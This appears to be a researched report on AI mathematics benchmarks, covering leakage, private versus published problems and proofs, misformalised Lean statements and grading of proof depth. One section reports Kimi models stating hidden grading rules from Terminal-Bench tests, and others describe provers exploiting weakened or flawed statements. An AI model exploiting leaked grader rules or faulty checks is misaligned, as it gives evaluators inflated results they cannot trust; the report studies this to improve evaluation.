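Grading was also a problem, because limited time and money meant that only one person judged each part of a submission. Sorani and colleagues tested whether three AI models could grade submissions, with and without a pipeline that first ran the code and summarised each one. On written proofs, the models agreed with the human verdict 66.2% of the time without the pipeline and 63.3% with it. With the pipeline, they wrongly accepted fewer proofs (4.9% of verdicts instead of 7.1%) but marked down more correct ones. On code, the pipeline raised agreement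 to 63.3% from 54.2%, which a grader could have reached by answering "partial" every time.

### Each set works only once

After the release date, the problems and solutions are both on the web, and any later model may train on them. Abouzaid and colleagues accepted from the start that nobody could reuse their questions, because they wanted everyone to be able to examine them. For the later batches, First Proof also published the AI systems' solutions and the referees' comments on them, which are even better training material.

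*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that the system Ansatz had passed all ten problems in the second batch, one of them with a partial result. The ten included a problem in metric geometry on which no system had made substantial progress in June. But a model judged the proofs, whereas mathematicians had graded the June test, and the human solutions had been public for months by the time of the report. Readers therefore cannot treat the ten passes as an improvement on ProofCouncil's six.

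New problems are hard to find because each needs a short proof that nobody has published. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician creates and solves only a few suitable ones a year. First Proof tested AI systems on 30 problems across its three batches in 2026, while the Lean version of PutnamBench has 672. First Proof's second and third batches each needed about 30 expert referees. It plans a fourth batch for January 2027.

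A system with a search tool may also find a published key or solution online. In the second batch, the harnesses could fetch earlier papers during the test but not the official solutions, which were still private. In documented cases from First Proof's trials, models found or used earlier public material that gave away all or part of an answer. Anyone who repeats the test now has to block access to the released solutions, but this doesn't help if the model has already seen them in training.

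## Is it safer to hide the statements too, or to use unsolved problems?

First Proof can use each set of problems only once, because it publishes them after the test. A benchmark builder who never publishes the problems can keep testing new models on the same set, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. Another option is to publish problems that nobody has solved, so there is no solution to leak.

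### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 is a private set of mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI produced with expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists a current total of 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest level. The model being tested can run Python code. It submits a short program that returns its final answer, and its reasoning is not graded.

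Outsiders can read 12 sample problems, the prompt, the testing code and logs of models' attempts at the samples. They cannot check the other 326 problems for mistakes, and mistakes were common. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the previous version.

OpenAI can see much more. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has the statements and solutions apart from a held-out portion. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

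Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it only after announcing the benchmark in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know the details of the arrangement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

The exact terms appear in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which predates the June revision:

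| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI had | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The revision changed the totals, but OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

"Held out" meant different things in the two rows. OpenAI had the statements of all 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, so it could in principle have trained a model on them, using the model's most common answer to each problem in place of the solution. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems, but the statements still reach OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on them.

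OpenAI agreed not to train on the material. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a statement in which Epoch AI called the agreement verbal. Outsiders cannot verify that OpenAI has kept to it.

### What the held-out problems can reveal

If OpenAI's models learned from the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, solving 25% of them and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five were from the held-out 20.

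These results give no sign that OpenAI's access raised its scores, but the comparison could miss an advantage smaller than about 15 percentage points, the gap needed for statistical significance with 237 shared problems and 53 held-out ones. It also assumes that the two sets of problems are equally hard.

Results from a competitor are more reassuring. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Since OpenAI's access is exclusive, Anthropic must have reached that score without the shared solutions.

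Even when a problem is kept private, a model can find published research that makes it easier to solve. Epoch AI allows web searches during the test because the problems are not online. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed.

A private set can also become too easy for new models without leaking. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, equivalent to missing one of the 41 private problems, and declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the best models.

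### A private set of proofs

FrontierMath needs answers that a program can check, which excludes most research questions that call for a proof. *IMProofBench*, a 2025 plan by Schmitt, proposed a mostly private benchmark of proof problems at PhD level and above. Each problem has a main question requiring a full proof and several smaller ones with short answers. One example asks for a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind with exactly three edges, for every value of a parameter g. The smaller questions ask for the number when g is 3, 8 and 1,000.

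The organisers hold a sample solution and a 100-point marking scheme for each problem. Outsiders see a small public sample of problems and a full description of the method. Authors can withdraw a problem if it leads to research they want to publish, and the organisers may then add it to the public sample.

Schmitt wanted to hide the problems partly because a developer can exploit a benchmark without training on it, by testing many versions of a model and keeping the design changes that raise the score. A promise not to train on the problems would not prevent this. Schmitt writes that OpenAI used FrontierMath in this way. Secrecy might also attract mathematicians who do not want their problems to help make AI more capable.

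The plan would protect the problems in several ways. AI companies would agree not to keep the questions, and where possible the organisers would run early checks with open models on their own computers. In a large project, each contributor would see only some of the problems. The files would also contain a canary string, which is a unique piece of text. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files, but the string would not detect training on a single problem that someone had retyped elsewhere without it.

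People grade the proofs, so anyone who obtained the files would need experts to run the whole benchmark. They could still train a model on the sample solutions. Schmitt's document is a proposal, so it contains no evidence of how well these measures work.

### Models that know the hidden rules

Recent evaluations of AI agents suggest that hidden grading material can reach a model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents tasks to complete on a computer, then grades their work with tests they cannot see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined whether two models from Moonshot AI mentioned rules found only in those tests.

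One task is to harmonise a tune for four voices in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions do not specify how high or low each voice may go, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests use.

| Tasks on which the model stated a hidden rule | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 14.3% (9 of 63) | 1.6% (1 of 63) |
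| When asked to list its instructions | 51.5% (34 of 66) | 9.1% (6 of 66) |

An automatic judge produced these counts and may have made mistakes. A capable model can also guess some rules, since many textbooks list the standard vocal ranges for choirs. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the result of an earlier audit, which found hidden rules in 23.3% of Kimi K3.1's attempts and none of Kimi K3's. When the auditors edited a task file to contradict one of these rules, Kimi K3.1 still followed the old rule.

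How the model learned the rules is unclear. The tests may have been in its training data, since anyone who runs Terminal-Bench needs a copy of them. The model may instead have practised on the tasks and learned the rules from the rewards it received. In that case, keeping the test files secret would not have been enough to prevent this. A developer who can repeatedly submit answers to a private benchmark could learn about its grader in the same way.

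### Publishing problems that nobody has solved

Three collections of open problems take different approaches to grading and scoring.

Formal Conjectures, which Google DeepMind maintains, is the largest such collection. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), it has 7,559 public statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. The rest are solved problems and simpler statements that help check the definitions. The open problems come from sources such as Wikipedia, research papers and a website that collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Lean checks each proposed proof, and a person then confirms that the proof does not exploit a mistake in how the problem was written in Lean.

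The maintainers chose a fixed list of 100 open statements to compare systems over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and its successor AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in early runs with modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the 100 as solved.

Epoch AI's second collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has a separate checking program, called a verifier, for each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the January 2026 pilot, which included the task of finding a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the pattern of symmetries known as the Mathieu group M23. No known search method could find such a polynomial, but a program can quickly test a proposed one.

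Epoch AI publishes the problem statements but not the verifiers. It sells access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems, and buyers must report any success to Epoch AI and the problem's author. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer at the full launch in July 2026. Unlike Tiers 1–4, this benchmark belongs entirely to Epoch AI.

Verifiers limit which problems the benchmark can include. They can confirm that a proposed object works, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems cannot be solved in the required form. Some verifiers also provide only strong numerical evidence of a solution. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough, according to the *FrontierMath* changelog.

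Epoch AI retires each problem once somebody solves it, so the benchmark gives no percentage scores and loses useful comparisons between models. After two people used GPT-5.4 Pro to get the first AI solution, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that three other models could also solve the problem at least some of the time. A record of who solved it first would make the models look further apart than they were.

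It can also be hard to decide whether humans or AI solved a problem. A team of mathematicians working with AI found the M23 polynomial. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans because the team could not clearly separate its own contribution from the AI's. A month later, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

### 68 Erdős problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős gives every model the same open problems and the same budget. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting from the 652 still unsolved in August 2026. They became 68 Lean conjectures, 50 of them taken from Formal Conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the procedure:

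1. The model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.
2. It may use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but has no internet connection.
3. It must prove either the conjecture or its negation in Lean.
4. Comparator, the tool that guards against altered statements and extra axioms, checks the proof.

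Allowing disproofs solves one of the difficulties with verifiers, because the model can submit a solution even if the conjecture is false. Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, was such a case. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If each number is double the last, as in this example, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction.

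That proof did not count towards Astra's score because it cost $405. Within the budget, Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, which was the best score at the launch on 1 September 2026. Two older OpenAI models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and different settings cost more than $220,000 and brought Astra's total to five.

A model can have the right mathematical ideas and still score low, because it also has to write them in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example from outside the benchmark. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to an Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to formalise, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the solution used.

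By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). This total is not comparable with Astra's 3% because it includes everyone's solutions, including those from larger budgets. Many came from one OpenAI release in early October. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted results on 372 open problems in that release, out of about 4,000 problems the model had attempted. Of these results, 63% were full solutions.

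### An open problem may already have a solution

A problem counts as open when the people who list it know of no solution, but they may have missed one. Of the 17 statements that Formal Conjectures reclassified, three had already been settled in the literature. If three in every 100 of the 1,642 open statements had older solutions, there would be about 50, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. A model could have learned such a solution in training and appear to discover it.

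Lists of unsolved problems also lag behind new results. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Epoch AI marked the problem of finding one with 668 rows as solved on 12 August 2026. The paper on Formal Conjectures, which cites web pages consulted in late October, still gives this size as the first open case.

Models may also have been trained on partial results, which can leave much less to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range of cases, from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a new way. Such a combination can be real research, and experts may need time to decide where a proof falls in this range.

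Unpublished proofs could also contaminate a benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI argues that a model trained before August 2026 cannot have learned a solution to any of the 68 conjectures, because none was known. This assumes that no AI company had an unpublished proof in its training data. There is no evidence that one did, but companies do not publish every proof their internal models produce.

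Training on the statement alone is less of a concern for unsolved problems, because the first proof of one is new no matter how the model practised for it. Such practice can still distort comparisons between models.

### Leakage, inspection, cost and useful life

| | Public statements, withheld proofs | Private set | Unsolved problems in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How solutions can leak | Other people solve the problems and post their work | The holder, the funder or a tested company lets them out | A solution already exists unnoticed, or somebody publishes one |
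| What outsiders can inspect | Every statement | Samples, methods and scores | Every statement and every published proof |
| Main cost | Writing and checking the statements | Commissioning problems and finding errors without public help | Computing, at up to about $20,000 per model for FrontierMath Erdős |
| Useful life | Until proofs spread or models solve nearly everything | Until the set leaks or models solve nearly everything | For each problem, until somebody publishes a solution |

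Unsolved problems protect best against leaked solutions when a test begins, and outsiders do not have to trust the holder of a secret file. But unsolved problems are too hard to rank most models. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and 0% on the Erdős problems. A private set can include problems at many levels of difficulty, so it measures steady progress better if its holder is independent and no developer has special access.

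Unsolved problems also quickly become less useful for comparing models. All the models Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had training data ending in June 2026 or earlier, before any of the 17 solutions. For later models, Epoch AI proposes to leave out every problem solved before the model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. If a new model's data includes all 17 solutions, 51 conjectures remain. The two that Astra solved would be removed, so its original score on the remaining set would be zero. Any new model that solved one of the 51 would appear to beat Astra, even if it could not have solved the two that Astra did.

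## What does the field lose when proofs are not published?

A published proof gives outsiders something to check, study and build on. It also confirms that somebody has worked through the problem exactly as written, which is how people find many mistakes in formal statements. A benchmark's builders can get the second benefit without publishing, by writing proofs and keeping them private. PutnamBench has no canonical proofs, public or private, so it provides neither benefit.

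### Why writing a proof is the best test of a statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and a reviewer who knows the original problem can easily read the intended meaning into a faulty translation. Someone who tries to prove the statement has to use each condition exactly as written. If a condition is wrong, they may get stuck or finish suspiciously quickly.

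The forum thread in which Tsoukalas and colleagues announced PutnamBench contains two examples. The first complaint was about 2008 B5, a problem on functions that preserve denominators. The Lean statement should have said that a function has this property if and only if it is x + n or −x + n for some integer n, but it gave the property as the default value of a parameter. Anyone who uses a Lean theorem can replace a default, so the theorem has to hold for every possible property. It fails for continuity, for example, because x² is continuous but has neither form. The statement was therefore impossible to prove. Another reader soon found the same kind of default in 1988 A2.

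The other example concerns the area of a triangle, which PutnamBench defined as the volume of the region enclosed by the three corners. This works in the plane, where Lean's "volume" is ordinary area. But one problem put its triangle in three-dimensional space, where a flat figure has no volume, so every triangle had an area of zero. Eric Wieser spotted this and suggested a different measure. Joseph Myers then pointed out that the new measure would also give wrong areas, because the problem's coordinates used a non-standard notion of distance. Myers concluded that it is hard to be confident in a formal statement until someone has formalised a solution.

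A problem can be flawed because the area it asks about is always zero. Proving that the area is below a positive bound is then trivial, and proving that it is above the bound is impossible.

A proof is an imperfect test of a problem statement, because a statement that covers only half of the original question can still have a valid proof. Somebody still has to compare the statement with the original, and language models do this unreliably. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) asked Lean experts to recheck translations. An automated judge had rated 97% of them correct, but the experts accepted only 66%. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, GPT-5.2 instead reported too many errors. It caught 91% of the known errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real.

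### Errors that surfaced years after release

The miniF2F benchmark of 488 problems came out in 2021. As late as April 2025, the Kimina Prover team reported errors that made five of the benchmark's theorems unprovable. Jason Rute, replying that month to Baksys (2025) in *Kimina Prover Preview*, suggested running a prover on the negation of every miniF2F problem, since a proof of the negation would show that the original statement is false.

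Ospanov and colleagues published a full check in November 2025. They found 16 statements that nobody could prove as written and mismatches between the formal and informal versions of more than half the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements and supplied formal proofs for all 488 problems.

Some errors may still remain. In June 2026, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reported eight machine-certified defects in each of the two corrected versions, including three statements with counterexamples. A statement with a counterexample cannot be proved, so either one of the two papers is wrong or they cover different files.

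PutnamBench's errors also took years to find, although volunteers had been fixing its statements since its release in 2024. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that its Aleph prover had corrected 28 statements, or 4.2% of the 672 Lean problems, while working on the proofs. Aleph had both the English and Lean versions of each problem and proposed a change when they did not match. People at the company checked each change, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 28.

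Logical Intelligence reported these corrections without publishing the proofs, so a benchmark's statements can be fixed while the proofs stay private. But this works only if the people who write the proofs report the errors. The corrections also came two years late, after many developers had tested their provers on the faulty statements.

The largest classified collection of such errors comes from *Formal Conjectures*, whose contributors had fixed 291 misformalisations by May 2026.

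| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of the original | 140 (48%) | The question is whether a certain graph exists, but the Lean version fixes its vertices in advance |
| Misunderstanding of Lean's definitions | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" includes coefficients that are zero |
| Unstated convention in the source | 23 (8%) | The source means "for all large enough N", but the Lean version covers every N |
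| Miscopying in the literature | 15 (5%) | A later paper has "subgraph" where the original had "induced subgraph" |
| Syntax | 9 (3%) | A bracket is in the wrong place |
| Mathematical mistake in the source | 1 (0.3%) | The source's statement is not what its author intended |

The example about odd coefficients shows how small such an error can be. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those beyond its degree are zero, which is even. The original definition required every coefficient to be odd, so no polynomial satisfied it. Any theorem beginning "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true because there were no such polynomials.

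Open problems have no proofs that could expose such errors, so the maintainers use other checks. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and most of its apparent successes turn out to be misformalisations. The maintainers also encourage contributors to prove small test theorems about each new definition. For instance, a test that x + 1 has only odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. In the first tagged release, tests and other basic facts about definitions made up 23.8% of the 2,615 statements. A benchmark that withholds its main proofs could publish tests like these with little risk.

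### How faulty statements distort scores

An impossible problem lowers every prover's score because it counts towards the total but cannot be solved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a small experiment with 20 unprovable statements from four datasets. Two provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two.

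A weakened problem raises scores instead. Some miniF2F statements, for example, asked for a proof about non-negative numbers when the original covered all real numbers. Ospanov and colleagues tested provers on the old and corrected versions of the 244 problems in the benchmark's test half, with 32 attempts per problem. These are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B:

| Fault in the original statement | Problems | Solved before correction | Solved after correction |
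|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible to prove | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |

The model's overall score fell 5.3 points, from 73.4% to 68.1%. The three groups account for 4.9 of these points, a net loss of 12 problems. The five extra solutions in the first group partly offset the losses in the other two, so the change in the total understates how much was wrong with the benchmark. Some of the losses may also be unrelated to difficulty, because if the model had seen the old statements in training, any change of wording could have lowered its score.

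Late corrections also make scores harder to compare. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* lists five widely used versions of miniF2F and notes that papers often do not specify which one they used. A prover could not score above 94.7% on the original test half, because 13 of its 244 problems cannot be proved. *Formal Conjectures* describes miniF2F as routinely solved at over 99%, so it must be referring to a corrected version. *Formal Conjectures* uses frozen, numbered releases, and a correction goes only into the next one.

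*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The 4,833 warnings from its automatic checkers are a poor guide to how many statements are wrong, because many versions share the same problems and most warnings concern possible pitfalls, such as a potential division by zero, which Lean evaluates as zero. Only 398 warnings came with a machine-checkable certificate of a real defect. Half of those were for uses of an axiom or placeholder in ProverBench that a prover might be able to cite in place of a proof.

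### The case for complete benchmarks

Yousefzadeh and Cao would prevent these errors by requiring benchmarks to be complete from the start, which they define as having informal statements, formal statements, informal proofs and formal proofs. A benchmark's creators would be responsible for all four and could use any tools they liked. The corrected miniF2F, which Yousefzadeh co-wrote, puts much of this into practice.

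Yousefzadeh and Cao argue that when a benchmark has no public proofs, several research groups may each spend months writing the same ones. They estimate that one person who knows Lean could have written proofs for all of miniF2F in several months, whereas the community took four years to find the benchmark's errors piecemeal. Small groups lose most, because they lack the resources to both write the proofs and train a competitive model.

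Requiring complete proofs would have made PutnamBench much smaller or delayed it for a long time in 2024, when the provers its creators tested could solve only six problems. Since then, the cost has fallen. Aleph's proofs of all 672 problems cost $49,714 in computing, not counting attempts on the 28 faulty statements before they were corrected. Builders of a similar benchmark could now pay to test their statements with a prover before release, whether or not they published the proofs. But people would still have to write the proofs for a benchmark beyond today's provers.

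Yousefzadeh and Cao also object that outsiders cannot check results. Their example is Kimina Prover, whose developers withheld its ten PutnamBench proofs. To find out which ten problems it had solved, an outsider would have had to run the model on all 657 problems then in the set, with 192 attempts at each. Yousefzadeh and Cao estimate that this would take a couple of weeks on several graphics processors.

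Publishing proofs has let readers notice false successes. A proof of an Olympiad problem released with BFS-Prover ended with the command `swap`, which only reorders the remaining goals. The command needs at least two unproved goals, so the proof was incomplete. An earlier paper on DeepSeek-Prover included, as a showcase example, a proof that worked only because the formal problem contained a false assumption.

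A proof can also help readers determine what a prover has achieved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 by exploiting a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the Lean statement contained an unintended extra condition, but that Aristotle's proof did not use it. Both accounts may be right, since they describe different faults. Readers need the proof to check which conditions it used, and they could not detect either fault from a score alone.

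The third complaint is that researchers cannot see how far a failed attempt fell short. Kimina Prover's failed proof of problem 6 from the 1985 International Mathematical Olympiad had three lines, while a human-written proof has more than 1,200. On an easier algebra problem, its failed attempt had 44 lines, while the complete proof has about 100. A researcher who expects ten-line proofs would choose a different model and memory limit from one who expects thousand-line proofs.

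Line counts are only a rough guide, because a failed attempt may have taken a shorter route and missed a single step. But they show the scale of the task, and developers can publish them without revealing any proofs. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph's proofs ranged from 7 to 7,598 lines. Yousefzadeh and Cao want such figures reported with every score, along with the number of problems that Lean's automatic tactics can solve unaided. For example, one PutnamBench problem needs only `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities.

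A good informal proof can help a model solve a problem. Kimina Prover's 7-billion-parameter model failed 32 times on a problem from the 1987 AIME, then succeeded on its first attempt after the informal proof that came with the problem was corrected. This is a single case, but a benchmark without informal proofs doesn't allow this kind of experiment.

### Would published proofs spoil the test?

Yousefzadeh and Cao argue that models would struggle to reproduce the proofs even if developers trained on them. The closest they come to evidence is their test of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, whose developers mentioned training on the validation half of miniF2F. The model solved only 64% of the 244 problems in that half, with 32 attempts at each. But the developers did not say how many of the proofs for those problems they had used, so some of the failures may be on problems whose proofs the model never saw.

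Training on the validation half may well have helped. Ospanov and colleagues measured the same model at 63.9% on that half and 50.0% on the test half. The test half had ten more impossible problems, which explains at most about four points of the gap. The rest could come from the training or from other differences in difficulty.

Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that Yousefzadeh and Cao are right about a single accidental copy of a solution but wrong about deliberate training, since models trained on enough copies could reproduce the solutions.

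Yousefzadeh and Cao's other evidence was that miniF2F's Olympiad problems had stayed hard after their proofs became public. Provers have since solved nearly all of miniF2F, so this argument no longer holds. That doesn't show that the public proofs were the cause, because provers have also solved all of PutnamBench, whose proofs mostly stayed private.

Yousefzadeh and Cao also draw a comparison with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to train and test image-recognition systems. They argue, citing a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, that public labels helped computer vision progress without making systems worse at recognising new images. They add that many researchers made useful contributions without knowing what a "Latrodectus mactans" (a black widow spider) looks like, and that machine-learning researchers similarly should not have to learn Lean to work on provers.

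The comparison with computer vision supports their point about access better than their point about contamination. They say that computer-vision researchers generally release their data, models and code, so others can check whether a system trained on the test images. Developers of leading provers seldom allow such checks. A published proof is also the complete output that a prover is tested on producing, whereas an ImageNet label only names a category.

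### Publication cannot be undone

The main argument for withholding proofs is that a benchmark's builder can release private proofs later but cannot take back published ones, and cannot find out which models have trained on them as long as developers keep their training data secret.

A benchmark's builders cannot make developers disclose their training data, although Yousefzadeh and Cao expected developers to become more open about it. The developers with the best results had the least reason to do so. In 2025, the best prover from research with open models and data solved about 40% of miniF2F by Yousefzadeh and Cao's estimate, while Kimina Prover's developers reported 70.8%.

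They don't object to training on test problems if the developer is open about it. They even suggest releasing all the proofs for miniF2F and PutnamBench and studying what it takes to train a model to reproduce them. This could be a useful experiment, but outsiders could not then tell whether a developer who disclosed nothing had also trained on the proofs.

Publishing a proof cannot be undone, which is a good reason to delay publication but not a reason to leave the proof unwritten. Private proofs could leak, but writing proofs for miniF2F and PutnamBench would have caught many of the errors in those benchmarks before release.

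### Compromises between secrecy and publication

A benchmark can show proofs only to auditors, as PutnamBench already does for entries to its leaderboard. The auditors can catch invalid proofs, but outsiders have to trust the benchmark's team, and other researchers still cannot learn from the proofs or reuse them.

Builders could publish the proofs for some problems as a validation set and withhold the rest. Researchers would then have worked examples to study, and the builders could estimate how many errors remain. If PutnamBench's creators had written proofs for 100 randomly chosen problems, they would have expected to find about four of the 28 errors that Aleph later corrected. They would have had a rough idea of the error rate, but about 24 errors would have remained.

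Tsoukalas and colleagues proposed splitting PutnamBench by year when they announced it, with older problems for validation or training and newer ones for testing. They said the leaderboard would probably accept only results that followed the agreed split. Researchers do not seem to have adopted the split, since the March 2025 PutnamBench update and Aleph's 2026 result both count the full set. AlphaProof's developers chose their own test problems. The original miniF2F has separate validation and test halves, but the corrected version includes proofs for both.

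First Proof releases its solutions as soon as each round of testing ends, which is possible because it never reuses the problems. PutnamBench has no fixed end date. Now that a prover has solved all of its problems, withholding the proofs does little to help compare the strongest systems, though it may still protect comparisons between weaker ones. Logical Intelligence's announcement gives no date for releasing its proofs.

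**Publication after a delay.** The Lean formalisation leaderboard lean-eval introduced this for submitted proofs in September 2026. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, a submission goes through these steps:

1. The entrant selects a problem and an exact version of the proof, in a public or private code repository.
2. LeanEval stores an encrypted private copy, which it may keep indefinitely even if the proof fails.
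3. Comparator checks the proof, and LeanEval lists an accepted result publicly.
4. By default, LeanEval publishes the accepted proof two calendar months later, under a licence that lets others reuse it.

An entrant with a private repository can choose to withhold the proof, and the leaderboard marks the solution as withheld. The entrant can later switch to a scheduled release, but cannot switch back. Proofs from public repositories must use the scheduled release. These rules apply to the new submission service, while entries through the older form keep their previous policy.

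The delay gives the first solver two months before others can copy the proof. After that, a model may train on it or an entrant may resubmit it, because Comparator checks whether a proof is correct, not who found it.

Delaying the release of proofs also does nothing to check a statement before people start working on it. The organisers of lean-eval review new problems, but *Lean Eval*, LeanEval's guide for contributors, makes an informal solution optional and does not require a formal one. The organisers also typically dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single query. This keeps the benchmark difficult, but it removes statements that a proof has just tested and leaves in any that are impossible to prove. The guide gives every statement a revision number, so a result can identify which version it refers to if someone later finds a mistake.

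## Can depth of reasoning be judged without a published reference proof?

PutnamBench scores a prover by the number of theorems it proves, so a theorem that needs only the automatic tactic `linarith` counts as much as one whose proof runs to thousands of lines. To judge how deeply a model reasons, readers have to look at its proofs, and the obvious way to judge those is to compare them with a good human proof. Outsiders cannot do this if the benchmark withholds its reference proofs or never had any, though how much that matters depends on what they mean by depth.

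### Three meanings of depth

Depth can mean the number of steps that build on one another. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, offer a way to make this exact, although their aim is to check proofs, not measure them. They divide a proof into modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and short argument, and draw an arrow from each module to those whose conclusions it uses. The arrows cannot form a loop, since the argument would then be circular. The number of modules on the longest path along the arrows is a natural measure of depth. It is 20 for a chain of 20 lemmas that each rest on the one before, but only two for a proof that checks 20 separate cases, since each path contains one case and the conclusion.

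In the proof of Putnam 2008 B5, the problem about functions that preserve denominators, the longest path has about five modules. Certain slopes are whole numbers, so the derivative at every fraction is a whole number. The derivative is therefore constant, so the function is a straight line, and its slope must be 1 or −1. The count depends on how finely the reader divides the argument. Barkallah and colleagues point out that someone could put a whole complicated proof into a single module.

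Depth can also mean that the proof needs an idea that does not follow from routine methods. In B5, the idea is to compare the function's values at r/s and r/s + 1/(sn). Someone who has studied calculus can probably do the rest. Putnam 1988 B1 needs one small idea, the choice of three numbers, and has almost no chain of steps.

Finally, depth can mean distance from known results. A proof may contain a long chain of reasoning and a brilliant step but still follow a published paper throughout. To judge how far a proof departs from known results, a grader has to know the literature as well as the proof.

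| Kind of grading | Dependent steps | New idea | Distance from known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
| Proof assistant | Checks every step, and a program can count them | Not visible | Not visible |
| Judge with the proof alone | Checks them, with some mistakes | Visible if the judge recognises the hard step | Visible if the judge knows the field |
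| Judge with a reference solution | Also sees how much a failed attempt lacks | Visible whether the proof shares the reference's main idea | Little help |
| Expert with a reference and the literature | As above | As above | Visible as far as the search goes |

### What a correct answer can hide

Putnam 1988 B5 asks for the rank of a matrix with 2n + 1 rows, and the answer is 2n. The matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that reflecting it across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry. A skew-symmetric matrix with an odd number of rows has determinant zero, so the rank is at most 2n. A model that stops there and answers 2n is correct, but it hasn't proved that the rank is at least 2n. Skew-symmetry alone doesn't prove this, because an all-zero matrix is also skew-symmetric and has rank 0.

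To finish, the model has to show that the rank is at least 2n. One way is to delete the first row and the first column. The remaining 2n × 2n matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1 or −1 everywhere else, so its determinant is odd and therefore nonzero. A grader who sees only "2n" cannot tell whether the model did this, stopped halfway, or worked out the rank for n = 1, 2 and 3 and guessed the pattern.

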